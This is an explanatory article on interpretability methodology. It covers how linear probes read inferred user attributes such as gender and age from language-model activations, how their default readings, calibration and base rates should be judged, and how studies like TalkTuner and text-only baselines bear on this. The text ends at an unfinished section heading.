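# Probing language model activations for inferred author and user attributes

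## What an attribute probe measures and what its default reading means

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it processes text, it also estimates attributes of the author, such as gender, age and education. When the author is a person chatting with the model, these estimates make up its user model. The model learns to make these estimates during training and represents them in its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for every token at every layer.

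Researchers read such estimates with linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict an attribute from the activations. Most researchers want to know how accurate a probe can be when the text contains good clues. It is less clear what a probe should output when the text contains almost none. A gender probe returns a number even when someone asks how long to boil an egg. *What gives you away*, a blog post, reports a reading of 0.94 male for a neutral question. Such a reading could be a reasonable guess about who uses chatbots, a prejudice in the model, or a side effect of how the probe was built. The answer depends on what one compares the number with and how one scores the probe.

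### Why predicting text involves guessing the author

Information about the author makes the next word easier to predict. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Three types of author write it in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes, and no article carries a name. A good predictor of such articles has to compute, in effect,

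P(next | text so far) = Σ P(author type | text so far) × P(next | author type, text so far),

where the sum runs over the three types. By Bayes' rule, the first factor is proportional to the share of articles that the type writes, times the probability that such an author would have produced the text so far. Before the first proposition there is no text to weigh, and the factor is simply one third for each type.

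Andreas trained a small neural network (an LSTM, an older design than today's transformers) on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long. A linear model that read the network's internal state at the fifth proposition then classified the author type correctly in 98% of new articles. That is about the highest possible accuracy, which would be 97.9% if the two sets of beliefs are equally large and do not overlap, and authors pick from them at random. Under those assumptions, one O-type article in 16 opens with five propositions from the same set, so it can't be distinguished at that point from an article by an A or a B.

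The network also generated articles from scratch. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type and 36% only an O-type. These shares came close to the base rate, the share of a stated population that has the attribute. The internal state affected the output. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. In steering, a similar method now used on much larger models, researchers add a direction to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

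Ordinary text is messier than this encyclopedia, but the same incentive applies. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it any star ratings. A single neuron still predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) mathematically models each document as having a latent context that changes the probabilities of the next word. A writer's age or gender can be part of that context, but only as far as it affects the words, and where it has no effect, estimating it well doesn't improve prediction.

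### How a logistic probe works

For an attribute with two values, the usual probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer and one token, usually taken from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. The vector w holds one weight for every entry of h, and b is a constant, the intercept. Their sum z = w·h + b is a log-odds, or logit: z = ln(p/(1−p)). Evidence adds up on this scale. A probability of 0.5 is 0 logits, 0.6 is 0.41, 0.7 is 0.85 and 0.94 is 2.75. A cue worth one logit moves the reading by one logit wherever it started, although in probabilities the same move looks big near 0.5 and tiny near 1. (For attributes with more than two values, such as age bands, the probe computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.)

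In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) use a typical recipe to train probes to detect wrong answers to medical questions. They ran correct and incorrect answers through four language models without changing the models' weights, recorded the activations at the last token of the question, and fitted a logistic regression. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy, which is −ln p for an example with label 1 and −ln(1−p) for an example with label 0. Some probes use a different loss, such as those in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which minimise the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

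Fitting usually includes a penalty on large weights. Activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and training sets often don't have many more examples than that, so some choice of w may well separate the two classes without error. In that case, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because larger weights always lower the cross-entropy a little further. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) mentions this known problem in passing. The penalty keeps the weights finite, so how close the readings come to 0 and 1 depends partly on how strong a penalty the researcher chose.

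### Three things to compare a reading with

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get a stripped screw out of a wall, and a probe reads a 0.8 probability that she is male. The reading favors the wrong sex, but a single case cannot show that the probe is faulty, since a fifth of the people it reads at 0.8 should be women. Calibration, the agreement between stated probability and frequency, can be checked over many people. About 70% of the cases that a probe reads at 0.7 should have the attribute.

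One can also compare the reading with the model's stated belief, meaning the attribute or distribution it gives when asked about the person. *DAIQ* (2025) audits such stated beliefs by giving models questions with no explicit demographic information and measuring whether they still attribute a gender or race to the writer. If a model answers "a man, with 80% probability" and the probe's reading for "man" is 0.8, the two agree perfectly, regardless of who typed the message.

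The label in the probe's training data is different again, and the probe is fitted to that label alone. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) constructs 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which the user discloses a gender, a race and a class, spread evenly over the combinations. The label "male" in such a data set describes the script, since no man wrote the message and there is no true attribute behind it. The label also does not record what the model would have answered about the user.

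These distinctions matter most when a reading looks wrong. If a probe reads 0.94 for male in a population that is 60% male, it may be distorting a sound internal estimate, or it may be accurately reflecting an estimate that is skewed much too far towards men. Adjusting the probe to fit its labels does not show which is true. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about probes for truth. It treats calibrated outputs as probabilities over the labelled classes and adds that calibration alone cannot show that they are the model's own credence. High accuracy does not prove this either. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) got 0.92 to 0.98 on one well-known set of user dialogues with a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words but not the activations.

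### What a probe should report without evidence

The default reading is a probe's output when the prompt gives little or no evidence about the attribute. Posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the evidence, so with no evidence an ideal estimator outputs the base rate. For a probe that estimates the probability that the author is a man, 0.5 is the right default only if half of the people who write such prompts are men, though people sometimes treat it as the natural "don't know" answer.

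The correct default depends on the population. A model trained only on a large corpus would reflect the mix of authors in that corpus, weighted by how much text each contributed. If a third of the authors write half of the text, the correct default for that group is one half. Chatbot users are a different population, and so are the users who ask about stripped screws. If men send 60% of all messages to a service but 80% of its messages about home repair, the best default for a repair question is a 0.8 probability that the user is a man, even if the wording gives nothing else away. A prompt is neutral only relative to a population and a topic, so a reading of 0.94 could be badly off for the adults of a country but about right for a forum of hobby machinists.

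So anyone who calls a default reading biased or accurate should name a population and state what share of it has the attribute. A company may prefer its chatbot to treat every unknown user as though the reading were 0.5, but that is a decision about how to treat people, and calibration can't determine whether it is the right one.

### Class balance and the intercept

Where does a probe get its base rate from? Writing Bayes' rule in log-odds shows it:

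ln [P(male | h) / P(female | h)] = ln [P(h | male) / P(h | female)] + ln [P(male) / P(female)].

The first term on the right is the evidence in the activations and the second is the base rate. Logistic regression fits the sum, and its training set is the only source it has for the second term. With equal numbers of men and women in the training set, that term is ln 1 = 0. (The raw value of b means little by itself, because it also absorbs where the activations happen to be centred. A change in b is easier to interpret.)

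King and Zeng give the standard correction. If τ is the share of positives in the population and ȳ their share in the training set, one subtracts

ln [ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

from the intercept and leaves the weights alone. Take a probe that somebody trained on balanced classes and wants to use in a population that is 70% male. With ȳ = 0.5 and τ = 0.7, the correction adds ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85 logits, to every reading. A reading of 0.50 becomes 0.70, and 0.80 becomes 0.90. King and Zeng had more lopsided cases in mind. In their data on international conflict, only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of country pairs were wars, so a model that used all the wars and an equal number of peaceful pairs would need a correction of about −5.7 logits.

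If a probe without evidence falls back on the class mix in its training set, that mix explains a neutral reading of 0.94 only if about 94% of the training examples were male. If the training set was balanced, the correction for a population that is 70% male raises the reading from 0.94 to 0.97, even further from 70%.

All this assumes that the training set differs from the world only in its class proportions. King and Zeng require random (or complete) selection within each class, and they warn against accidentally selecting on other characteristics. Their example is a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients have cancer, but they are also the sort of people who seek out a doctor and get the right tests. This problem is acute in synthetic dialogues, because a "female user" in a script that discloses her gender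 does not write like a random woman asking a cooking question. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a comparable problem in ordinary tabular data. The analytic correction repaired the probabilities after random undersampling, which discards cases from the larger class. It failed after a method that adds artificial cases to the smaller class, because those change what the class looks like as well as its size. The same condition fails in synthetic dialogues, but Liu worked with decision-tree models, so the parallel with probes is only an analogy.

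### Neutral prompts lie outside many training sets

If every training dialogue contains a clear cue to the attribute, the probe is never fitted to prompts without one. It still returns a number for them, because w·h + b has a value for any h, but that number is an extrapolation from dialogues that contain cues.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how different the two situations are. They ran six models on sentences with a marker for gender, race, religion or age (such as "man" or "woman") and on matching sentences with an unmarked word such as "person". When every sentence carried a marker, the probes separated the groups perfectly in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. Their AUC was 1.000, which means that a randomly drawn member of one group always scored higher than a randomly drawn member of the other. When only 30% of the sentences carried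 a marker and the rest were labeled at random, AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. No probe could have done much better, because the expected maximum is about 0.755. If one sentence is drawn from each group, there is a 51% chance that at least one carries a marker, which allows a perfect probe to rank the pair correctly. In the other 49% of cases it can only guess and is right half the time, which adds 0.245 to the 0.51.

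Hai and Li found that unmarked sentences fell between the two marked clusters in 22 of the 24 combinations, typically about a quarter of the way from the midpoint to one of the clusters. They regard this offset as small, which is true for ranking sentences, but it can have a very large effect on probabilities. In their model of the data (two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread, s standard deviations apart), the log-odds at a distance of u standard deviations from the midpoint is s × u. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, they report s = 8.27 and an offset of 1.24, which gives about 10 logits, or a probability above 0.9999 for one gender on sentences that mention neither. For GPT-2 Medium, the figures are 14.15 and 0.12, which gives 1.7 logits, or a probability of 0.85. This is rough arithmetic, and a probe with a penalty on its weights would give less extreme numbers. But it suggests that a strong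 default can arise without the model strongly representing either value of the attribute, because the more cleanly the training examples separate, the more a slight displacement of the neutral prompts changes the log-odds.

Neutral text may also contain more evidence than it seems to. Hai and Li trained gender probes only on marked sentences, then applied them to 160 unmarked sentences about people in various occupations. The probes ranked male-dominated occupations above female-dominated ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. Some of this is legitimate inference, given who does these jobs. But the same probe can produce different default readings on "neutral" prompts about engineering and about nursing, so a single prompt is a poor basis for claims about the default.

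### Wrong numbers, excess confidence and collapse

A default reading can go wrong in several ways, and a common score makes them easier to compare. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for "male" and 0 for "female"; lower is better. Take prompts without any evidence from a population that is 60% male. A probe that always reads 0.94 scores

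0.6 × (0.94 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.94² = 0.002 + 0.353 ≈ 0.356.

A probe that always reads 0.60 has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, where lower is better. One that always reads 0.50 scores 0.25, and the confident default is much worse than either.

The gap has a simple form. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it step by step: if a group of cases all get the reading p and a fraction q of them are positive, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second part, 0.24 here, is what the base-rate forecast pays anyway. The first is the penalty for the wrong number, (0.94 − 0.60)² = 0.1156. Over many groups with different readings, the formula becomes

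Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², so lower values are better, despite the name. Resolution is the variance of q across the groups, and higher values improve the score. Uncertainty is the overall base rate times one minus the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecast that never varies has no resolution. The best attainable score on prompts without evidence is therefore the uncertainty term. The table applies this decomposition to five probes, using the same uninformative prompts from the population that is 60% male.

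| Readings | Top label | Mean reading | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 for everyone | male for all | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 for everyone | tie | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.40 for everyone | female for all | 0.40 | 0.280 |
| 0.90 for a random half, 0.30 for the others | male for half | 0.60 | 0.330 |
| 0.94 for everyone | male for all | 0.94 | 0.356 |

The probe at 0.40 is wrong but hardly overconfident, since its reading is close to one half, though on the wrong side. The probe that alternates between 0.90 and 0.30 is purely overconfident. Its mean reading equals the base rate, so a researcher who checked only the mean would pass it, but it makes distinctions between people that the prompts do not support and scores almost as badly as the constant 0.94.

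Collapse means giving nearly all low-evidence prompts the same label, whatever the mix of people who wrote them. The probes at 0.60 and 0.94 both do this, and their labels alone don't distinguish them, but the probe at 0.60 is perfectly calibrated. If the prompts contain no evidence, even an ideal reader has to put everybody on the same side of 0.5. Labeling every neutral prompt "male" therefore doesn't by itself show that a probe is flawed; one also has to check the probability. A system that acts on the label alone can still do harm, because it will treat all the women, 40% of its users in this example, as men.

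### Reliability diagrams, and measures that miss calibration

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It groups the readings into bins, such as ten of equal width, and plots the share of actual positives in each bin against the bin's mean reading. A calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident probe's points lie below it at high readings and above it at low ones. A constant reading of 0.94, when 60% of cases are positive, gives a single point at (0.94, 0.60). *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) replaces the hand-picked bins with an algorithm that fits a rising step curve to the data. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. It is 0.34 for the constant reading of 0.94.

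Accuracy does not reveal these calibration errors, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each reading falls. If 60% of cases are positive, a probe that always outputs 0.60 and one that always outputs 0.94 are both right 60% of the time. AUC and rank correlation depend only on the order of the readings, so adding 0.85 to every logit or tripling every logit changes neither measure. In Liu's experiments, undersampling the training data to equal classes raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186, while AUC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839.

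Linear probes can be well calibrated, but their record is mixed. Mishra and colleagues call the raw scores of their medical probes severely miscalibrated. Those probes still ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than two simpler signals, the model's uncertainty about its next tokens and the agreement between its repeated answers. In a small test, the probes in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), which distinguish human from machine authors, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 or less on all four kinds of text. An ECE below 0.05 generally passes as good calibration.

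Even a low ECE may reveal little about the default reading if the test set consists mostly of easy cases. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 prompts, of which 950 state the user's gender, half of them from men and half from women. The probe gives these a 0.99 or 0.01 probability that the user is male, and it is calibrated on them. The other 50 prompts are neutral and come from a population that is 60% male, but the probe reads them all at 0.94. They share the top bin with 475 clear prompts, so the bin's mean reading is 0.985 and the actual share of men is 0.953. The overall ECE is 0.017, which is well calibrated by the usual standard, even though the probe's reading is 34 percentage points too high on every neutral prompt. The error becomes visible only in a reliability diagram for the low-evidence prompts alone, which requires prompts from real people whose attributes have been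 recorded.

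## The 2024 probes for age, gender, education and class in LLaMa2Chat

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot model that Meta released in 2023, for four attributes of the user: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (class). They wanted to show people what the chatbot had inferred about them. Their prototype, TalkTuner, displays the readings in a dashboard beside the chat window and lets the user change them. Later studies adopted the method, including *What gives you away*, which applied it to the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

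### Role-played users

Few public conversations come with reliable facts about the people in them, so Chen and colleagues used synthetic ones. They prompted GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself to play users with an assigned attribute, such as being a child or upper-class, and to make the attribute show in the conversation. The released data contain between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute, according to Garg.

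The age categories were child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Education had three levels (some schooling, high school, and college or more), and so did class (lower, middle and upper). Gender was male or female. The group dropped an initial non-binary category after finding many problems in the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers, including the conflation of non-binary identity with sexual orientation, according to the project page *Demo of our TalkTuner system*.

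The categories are about equally common in the data, and the largest age category has a 0.25 share. A "child" probe that defaulted to the training proportions when it had no evidence would read 0.25, but few chatbots have that many children among their users. If 5% of a service's users are children, King and Zeng's correction subtracts about 1.85 logits from every "child" reading, which changes 0.25 to 0.05 and 0.80 to 0.39. As with other scripted dialogues, the correction works only if the role-played children write like real ones.

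Such a data set also leaves out, by design, people who reveal nothing about themselves, so a probe's reading for them is an extrapolation, as it was for Hai and Li's unmarked sentences.

### Reading probes and control probes

To read an attribute, Chen and colleagues appended the unfinished sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the conversation, as though the chatbot had begun to write it. They trained their reading probes on the activations at the last token of this sentence. At that token the model is about to predict a word that names the user's age or gender, so the activations should contain the information it would use for that prediction.

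The chatbot may not need the user's age to explain how to boil an egg, and may estimate it only when the appended sentence calls for an answer. In that case, a reading of "adult" would not show that the chatbot wrote the egg recipe for an adult. The reading is similar to a stated belief, since the probe is applied when the model is one word away from stating one. But the researchers fitted the probe to the role in the script, not to the word the model would have produced.

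Chen and colleagues also trained control probes, used for steering, on the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model's reply. On held-out conversations, the reading probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 and the control probes 0.91 to 0.96. The difference is small, so the activations before the extra sentence already contain most of what a probe needs to recover the assigned role.

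### What separate scores can express

Chen and colleagues trained one probe per category, an arrangement called one-versus-rest. The "child" probe learns to separate children from everyone else, the "adult" probe learns to separate adults from everyone else, and so on. Each is a logistic probe with its own score z, and its reading does not depend on the others. A forced choice instead divides a total of one among the categories:

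p(category k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the categories.

If all four age scores are −3, the one-versus-rest probes give each age group a probability of about 0.05, which suggests that the user resembles none of them. If all four scores are +3, each group gets about 0.95, as though the user resembled all of them. The forced choice gives every group 0.25 in both cases, so its probabilities don't distinguish the two cases.

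The four age probes can all score low at once, but no training example has this pattern because every role-played user belongs to exactly one age group. Without evidence of a user's age, well-fitted probes would each score about 0.25, but a program that displays only the highest score would still pick one age group.

For gender, the freedom all but disappears. The positive examples for the "male" probe are the negative examples for the "female" probe, so the two learn the same boundary from opposite sides. With the same data and the same penalty on large weights, the best solution is

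w_female = −w_male and b_female = −b_male.

The two readings then add up to one, so a reading of 0.94 for male comes with 0.06 for female. In practice, the sum can differ from one if training stops before the probes reach this solution. Low readings on both would then result from incomplete training and wouldn't show that the model represents the user as neither a man nor a woman.

### The dashboard's "unknown"

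Before the conversation starts, TalkTuner shows the user's attributes as "unknown". None of the probes has a category with that name, so the label must come from somewhere else. The dashboard might run the probes on an empty conversation and show "unknown" if every score falls below some threshold, or it might show the word as a placeholder until it runs the probes.

*Demo of our TalkTuner system* describes the confidence scores as calculated after each turn of conversation, so there would be no score to display before the first turn. This suggests that the word is a placeholder, but the published descriptions do not confirm it or rule out a threshold that could bring the word back later in a chat.

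Low scores on an empty conversation would be evidence about the default reading, though the actual scores would still be needed. A placeholder chosen by the designers would be compatible with any default, including a 0.94 probability that the user is male. One could find the default by appending the unfinished sentence to an empty chat and recording the scores of all the probes.

### Steering the user model

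The accuracies show only that the activations contain information about the assigned role. To test whether the chatbot uses it, Chen and colleagues added a probe's weight vector to the activations while the chatbot was answering:

h′ = h + N × w.

N sets the size of the shift in the model's activations, while the chat history stays the same. The test used 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

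As the researchers steered LLaMa2Chat harder towards "upper class", it recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments. When a dashboard user turned up "male", the chatbot suggested more masculine clothing. The control probes steered more effectively than the reading probes, even though they were less accurate classifiers.

A likely reason is that the two sets of probes are trained on activations from different points in the text. The reading probe for age is trained at the end of a sentence about the user's age, so part of what it learns may be the model's preparation for saying "child" or "adult". This is of little use when the chatbot is recommending a car. The control probe is trained at the point where an ordinary reply begins. A classifier can also put weight on features that help separate the groups but have no influence on the reply, and pushing the activations along those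 features won't change what the chatbot says.

The steering results are evidence that the model uses these directions, but they do not show which attributes it assigns to an unknown user by default. If LLaMa2Chat treated every unknown user as a middle-class man, pushing it towards "upper class" would still raise the prices, and pushing it towards "female" would still change the clothes. A model that started from a well-calibrated estimate could respond the same way. The researcher also chooses the strength N, so a large effect may require a larger shift than real conversations produce.

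### Nineteen people use TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues then had 19 people chat with LLaMa2Chat through the dashboard. The readings became more accurate as the conversations went on. After six turns, they were correct 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education. Eight participants said in interviews that the existence and accuracy of the user model surprised them.

The study's 78% average accuracy has to be compared with the best fixed guess for its own participants. Picking categories at random would be right 36% of the time on average (a quarter for age, half for gender and a third for education), but a fixed guess can do far better in a group of similar people. If all 19 participants had been college-educated adults, and about half of them men, a readout that always answered "adult, male, college" would have scored about 83% without using anything they typed. The improvement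 over the conversation is better evidence, because a readout that gives everyone the same labels at every turn can't improve.

Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Chen and colleagues describe women the model misclassified, and caution that the sample is small. If about half of the participants were women, each woman accounts for about ten percentage points of the women's average. One woman misclassified throughout could then produce most of the 11.8-point gap.

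The gap may arise because the probe sometimes defaults to "male". If it does so in a share e of all turns and is otherwise equally accurate for both sexes, its gender accuracy will be higher for men by e, because in those turns it is right about every man and wrong about every woman. A gap of 11.8 points on gender alone would require this default in about 12% of turns. If the gap is in an average over three attributes and only gender is affected, the default would have to occur in about 35% of turns. Alternatively, the women may have asked about subjects that the role-played men discussed more often, in which case the probe would be responding to misleading evidence rather than using a default. Comparing the readings for each woman's first message with those for her later ones would help separate the two explanations.

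Misreadings matter to users because the chatbot's answers vary with the readings. Participants noticed that the chatbot gave women less detailed answers than men, which often reduced their trust in it. Some also found the dashboard uncomfortable. One participant thought it "might be a little bit discomforting" for a poor person to have to set the class control to low.

### How much the words alone reveal

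In October 2026, Garg tested whether one could match Chen and colleagues' reported accuracies without a language model. Garg counted single words, pairs of adjacent words and strings of two to four characters in the released conversations, giving less weight to those that occur in many conversations. Garg then trained several types of classifier to predict the user's attribute from these counts. Four-fifths of the conversations were used to train and choose between the classifiers, and the rest were used for testing. A linear classifier did best every time.

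| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text only, all data | Text only, within LLaMa2Chat's data | Text only, GPT-3.5 to LLaMa2Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | no data | no data |
| Class | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The first two columns show Chen and colleagues' published accuracies, and the others show Garg's text-only baselines. Each reading probe's accuracy is within the 95% confidence interval of the baseline for all data, and each control probe's accuracy is below the baseline itself. The baselines are still 0.91 to 0.98 when they use only the user's messages, without the chatbot's replies.

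The cues can be obvious. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users and Know It*, a later blog post on age probes, gives the example of a user who likes dinosaurs and eating candy. The message consistently activated the "child" direction, but a classifier trained on messages from role-played children that mention "dinosaurs" and "candy" could make the same prediction without any understanding of childhood.

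The last column gives the accuracy of the classifier when it is trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's. Accuracy falls to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations, and the figures for class support this. On LLaMa2Chat's conversations, a classifier trained on the same model's data gets 0.97, while one trained on GPT-3.5's gets 0.90. For gender, the corresponding figures are 0.77 and 0.76, so changing the training data makes almost no difference. Gender is harder to tell from the words in LLaMa2Chat's conversations than in GPT-3.5's, where the text-only classifier gets 0.95.

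This makes LLaMa2Chat's gender conversations the most useful part of the data for testing the probes. If a probe scored 0.94 on those alone, it would be far more accurate than the baselines that use only the words. A score of 0.77 would mean that the published 0.94 is high mostly because users' gender is more obvious in GPT-3.5's conversations. Garg's re-test does not show which is true, because it compares the baselines with the published accuracies, which pool the two sources.

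### The room left for a probe to show anything

Garg's general proposal is to place every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that one can get from a restricted description of the input, in this case the counts. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them headroom and calculates how much of it the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

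Garg sets the ceiling for the user attributes to 1 because there is no way to estimate it. The gender reading probe then recovers (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. This share is very unstable because the confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89, which would make the share 45%, to 0.94, which would make it zero. With so small a gap, Garg prefers to compare the raw accuracies.

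Other probes have much more room to outperform a text-only classifier. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. Garg re-examined a case in which the probes were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations from Spanish. The text-only classifier scored 0.49, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.97, closing 94% of the gap between the text-only score and a perfect one. The words that distinguish true statements about numbers don't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the language model must have contributed something. The published accuracies for user attributes offer no comparable evidence, because the wording of the conversations reveals the answer.

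Garg concludes from the re-test that the accuracies cannot establish that LLaMa2Chat has a user model, but not that the model lacks one. A person who read a conversation full of references to homework and school buses would also conclude that the user is a child, and a word count reaching the same conclusion would be no reason to doubt that the person had formed an opinion.

The steering results are also unaffected, since a word count cannot explain why LLaMa2Chat recommends more expensive apartments when the direction that separates role-played rich and poor users is added to its activations. But a direction can affect the answers without accurately estimating who the user is. This one might partly represent how GPT-3.5 imagines rich people talk.

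Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probes on comments by real Reddit users, where the reading probe had an accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70. Garg's re-test does not cover these comments, so there is no text-only baseline for them. Without one, the 0.85 cannot be attributed to the model, since a classifier trained on word counts from the role-played conversations might also work on Reddit.

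Neutral prompts also leave almost no headroom, but this is because the ceiling is low, not because the floor is high as in the role-played conversations. Even the full text of a question about boiling an egg reveals next to nothing about the user, so no probe can beat a fixed guess by much, however good the model's picture of its users is. Showing that a model infers something about its users requires prompts between these extremes, with cues that take some knowledge of the world to interpret.

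### The follow-up on several open models

*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop poster by Chen, Wu and colleagues, extended the work to several open-weight chatbots. It reports directions for gender, age, education and class in the models' residual streams, and focuses on whether these directions affect the answers. The abstract calls the analysis "delicate" because the cues are subtle and confounding variables can produce similar effects.

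They used causal mediation analysis, which breaks the path from a cause to its effect into steps. Here the cause is the user's attributes in the input, the effect is the answer, and the model's internal representation of the user lies between them. They first used linear probes to measure how the attributes change the representation, then edited the representation directly and measured how the answers to 120 requests changed. They found that editing it had the same effect on the answers as stating the user's attributes in the prompt, and they describe the representation as causal in every model they tested.

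The comparison with a stated attribute makes this stronger evidence than steering alone, because almost any large push to the activations will change a chatbot's answers somehow. If the push towards "older adult" changes them in the same way as telling the chatbot that the user is an older adult, the push is much more likely to act on the model's representation of age. Garg's objection applies more strongly to the first step, because most of the data are again role-played conversations, this time by ChatGPT and LLaMA. For gender, the poster also tests the probes on Reddit comments, where they reached 89.5% without further training.

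A strong edit shows that the representation can change the answer, but not how much of the ordinary difference between answers to two users depends on it. One could test this by giving the model a conversation with a clear cue, holding the representation at its value for a different user, and checking whether the cue still changes the answer. If it does, the cue must also affect the answer in some other way, perhaps because the model responds directly to a word such as "homework".

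Chen and colleagues also measured each word's influence by removing it from the user's message and recording the change in the probe's reading. This can show which words lead a model to infer that a user is a woman or a teenager. The method measures each word's contribution relative to the reading for the remaining text, so probes that start at 0.94 male and 0.50 male could give every word the same contribution in log-odds.

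## A probe with a "no information" answer

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes with one category for each value of the attribute and one more for "no information". Chen and colleagues' probes had no category for users who had revealed nothing about the attribute.

### Introductions from templates

The study examined three open-weight chatbots: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The attributes were age (child, teenager, adult, older adult), gender (female, male, non-binary), race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White) and socioeconomic status, which the test users express as high or low income.

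Neplenbroek and colleagues wrote the user's side of the conversations from templates. They considered role-played conversations unsuitable because the model that writes them conveys the user's attributes mostly through stereotypes, so a researcher can't separate what users state about themselves from what their hobbies suggest. In the templates, an introduction either states the attribute, as in "Hi, I'm a grandmother", or reveals nothing, as in "Good morning".

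They trained the probes only on these introductions, using 1,282 for age, 1,082 for race, 882 for gender and 442 for income. After each introduction, they added Chen and colleagues' unfinished sentence about the user's attribute and recorded the activations there. They fitted a separate probe at every layer. In cross-validation, accuracy reached 100% within the first half of the layers in all three models.

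A program that searched for "grandmother" and a few dozen similar descriptions would also score 100%, so Garg's objection to the role-played data applies fully here. The interesting results come from conversations the probes were not trained on.

### What the extra answer does to the probabilities

Suppose that a neutral prompt gets a score of 2.75 for "male" and 0 for "female" (leaving "non-binary" aside). A forced choice between the two gives 0.94 for male, the same default that *What gives you away* reports. Now add a "no information" category with a score of 6. Its probability is

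exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(2.75) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.96,

which leaves 0.037 for male and 0.002 for female. The top answer has changed from "male" to "no information", as one would want.

But male is still almost 16 times as probable as female. The skew is only out of sight, and it can come back. If the "no information" score drops to 2 a few turns later and the others stay where they were, the probe reads 0.65 male, 0.31 no information and 0.04 female. The label has switched to "male" although the user has said nothing about gender. (A real probe fits all its weights together, so adding a category also changes the other scores somewhat.)

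Also, the "no information" category describes the conversation, while the others describe the user. Somebody who types only "good morning" still has a gender, so whether a "no information" reading of 0.96 is correct doesn't depend on who the user is. To compare the probe with a base rate, one has to set "no information" aside and rescale the remaining probabilities, which in this example gives 0.94 male again.

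Even so, an explicit way to abstain is better than none, and later readouts often lack one. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, offers only male, female and non-binary as values for gender.

### Forty-two greetings

The published templates include the training examples for the "no information" category. For gender, combining 40 sentence templates with 21 descriptions of a person gives 840 introductions. Another 42 examples reveal nothing about the person, and the same 42 are used for every attribute. They are all greetings, small talk or requests to ask for something, and they make up 3% of the training data for age and 10% for income.

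A probe could tell these 42 from the rest by detecting whether the text contains "I am" followed by a description of a person. It could also detect whether the model is ready to finish the appended sentence, which would be closer to the model's own uncertainty. The two always coincide in the training data, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting either. No user in the data says "I am a nurse" or mentions a mortgage. The race probe's "no information" examples never include "I am a woman", although that sentence doesn't indicate race.

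The 5% share of such introductions in the gender data is also far from realistic. If 95% of a service's users never state their gender, King and Zeng's correction would add about 5.9 logits to "no information". But 42 greetings are not a fair sample of what those users write.

### Six rounds about bread and water

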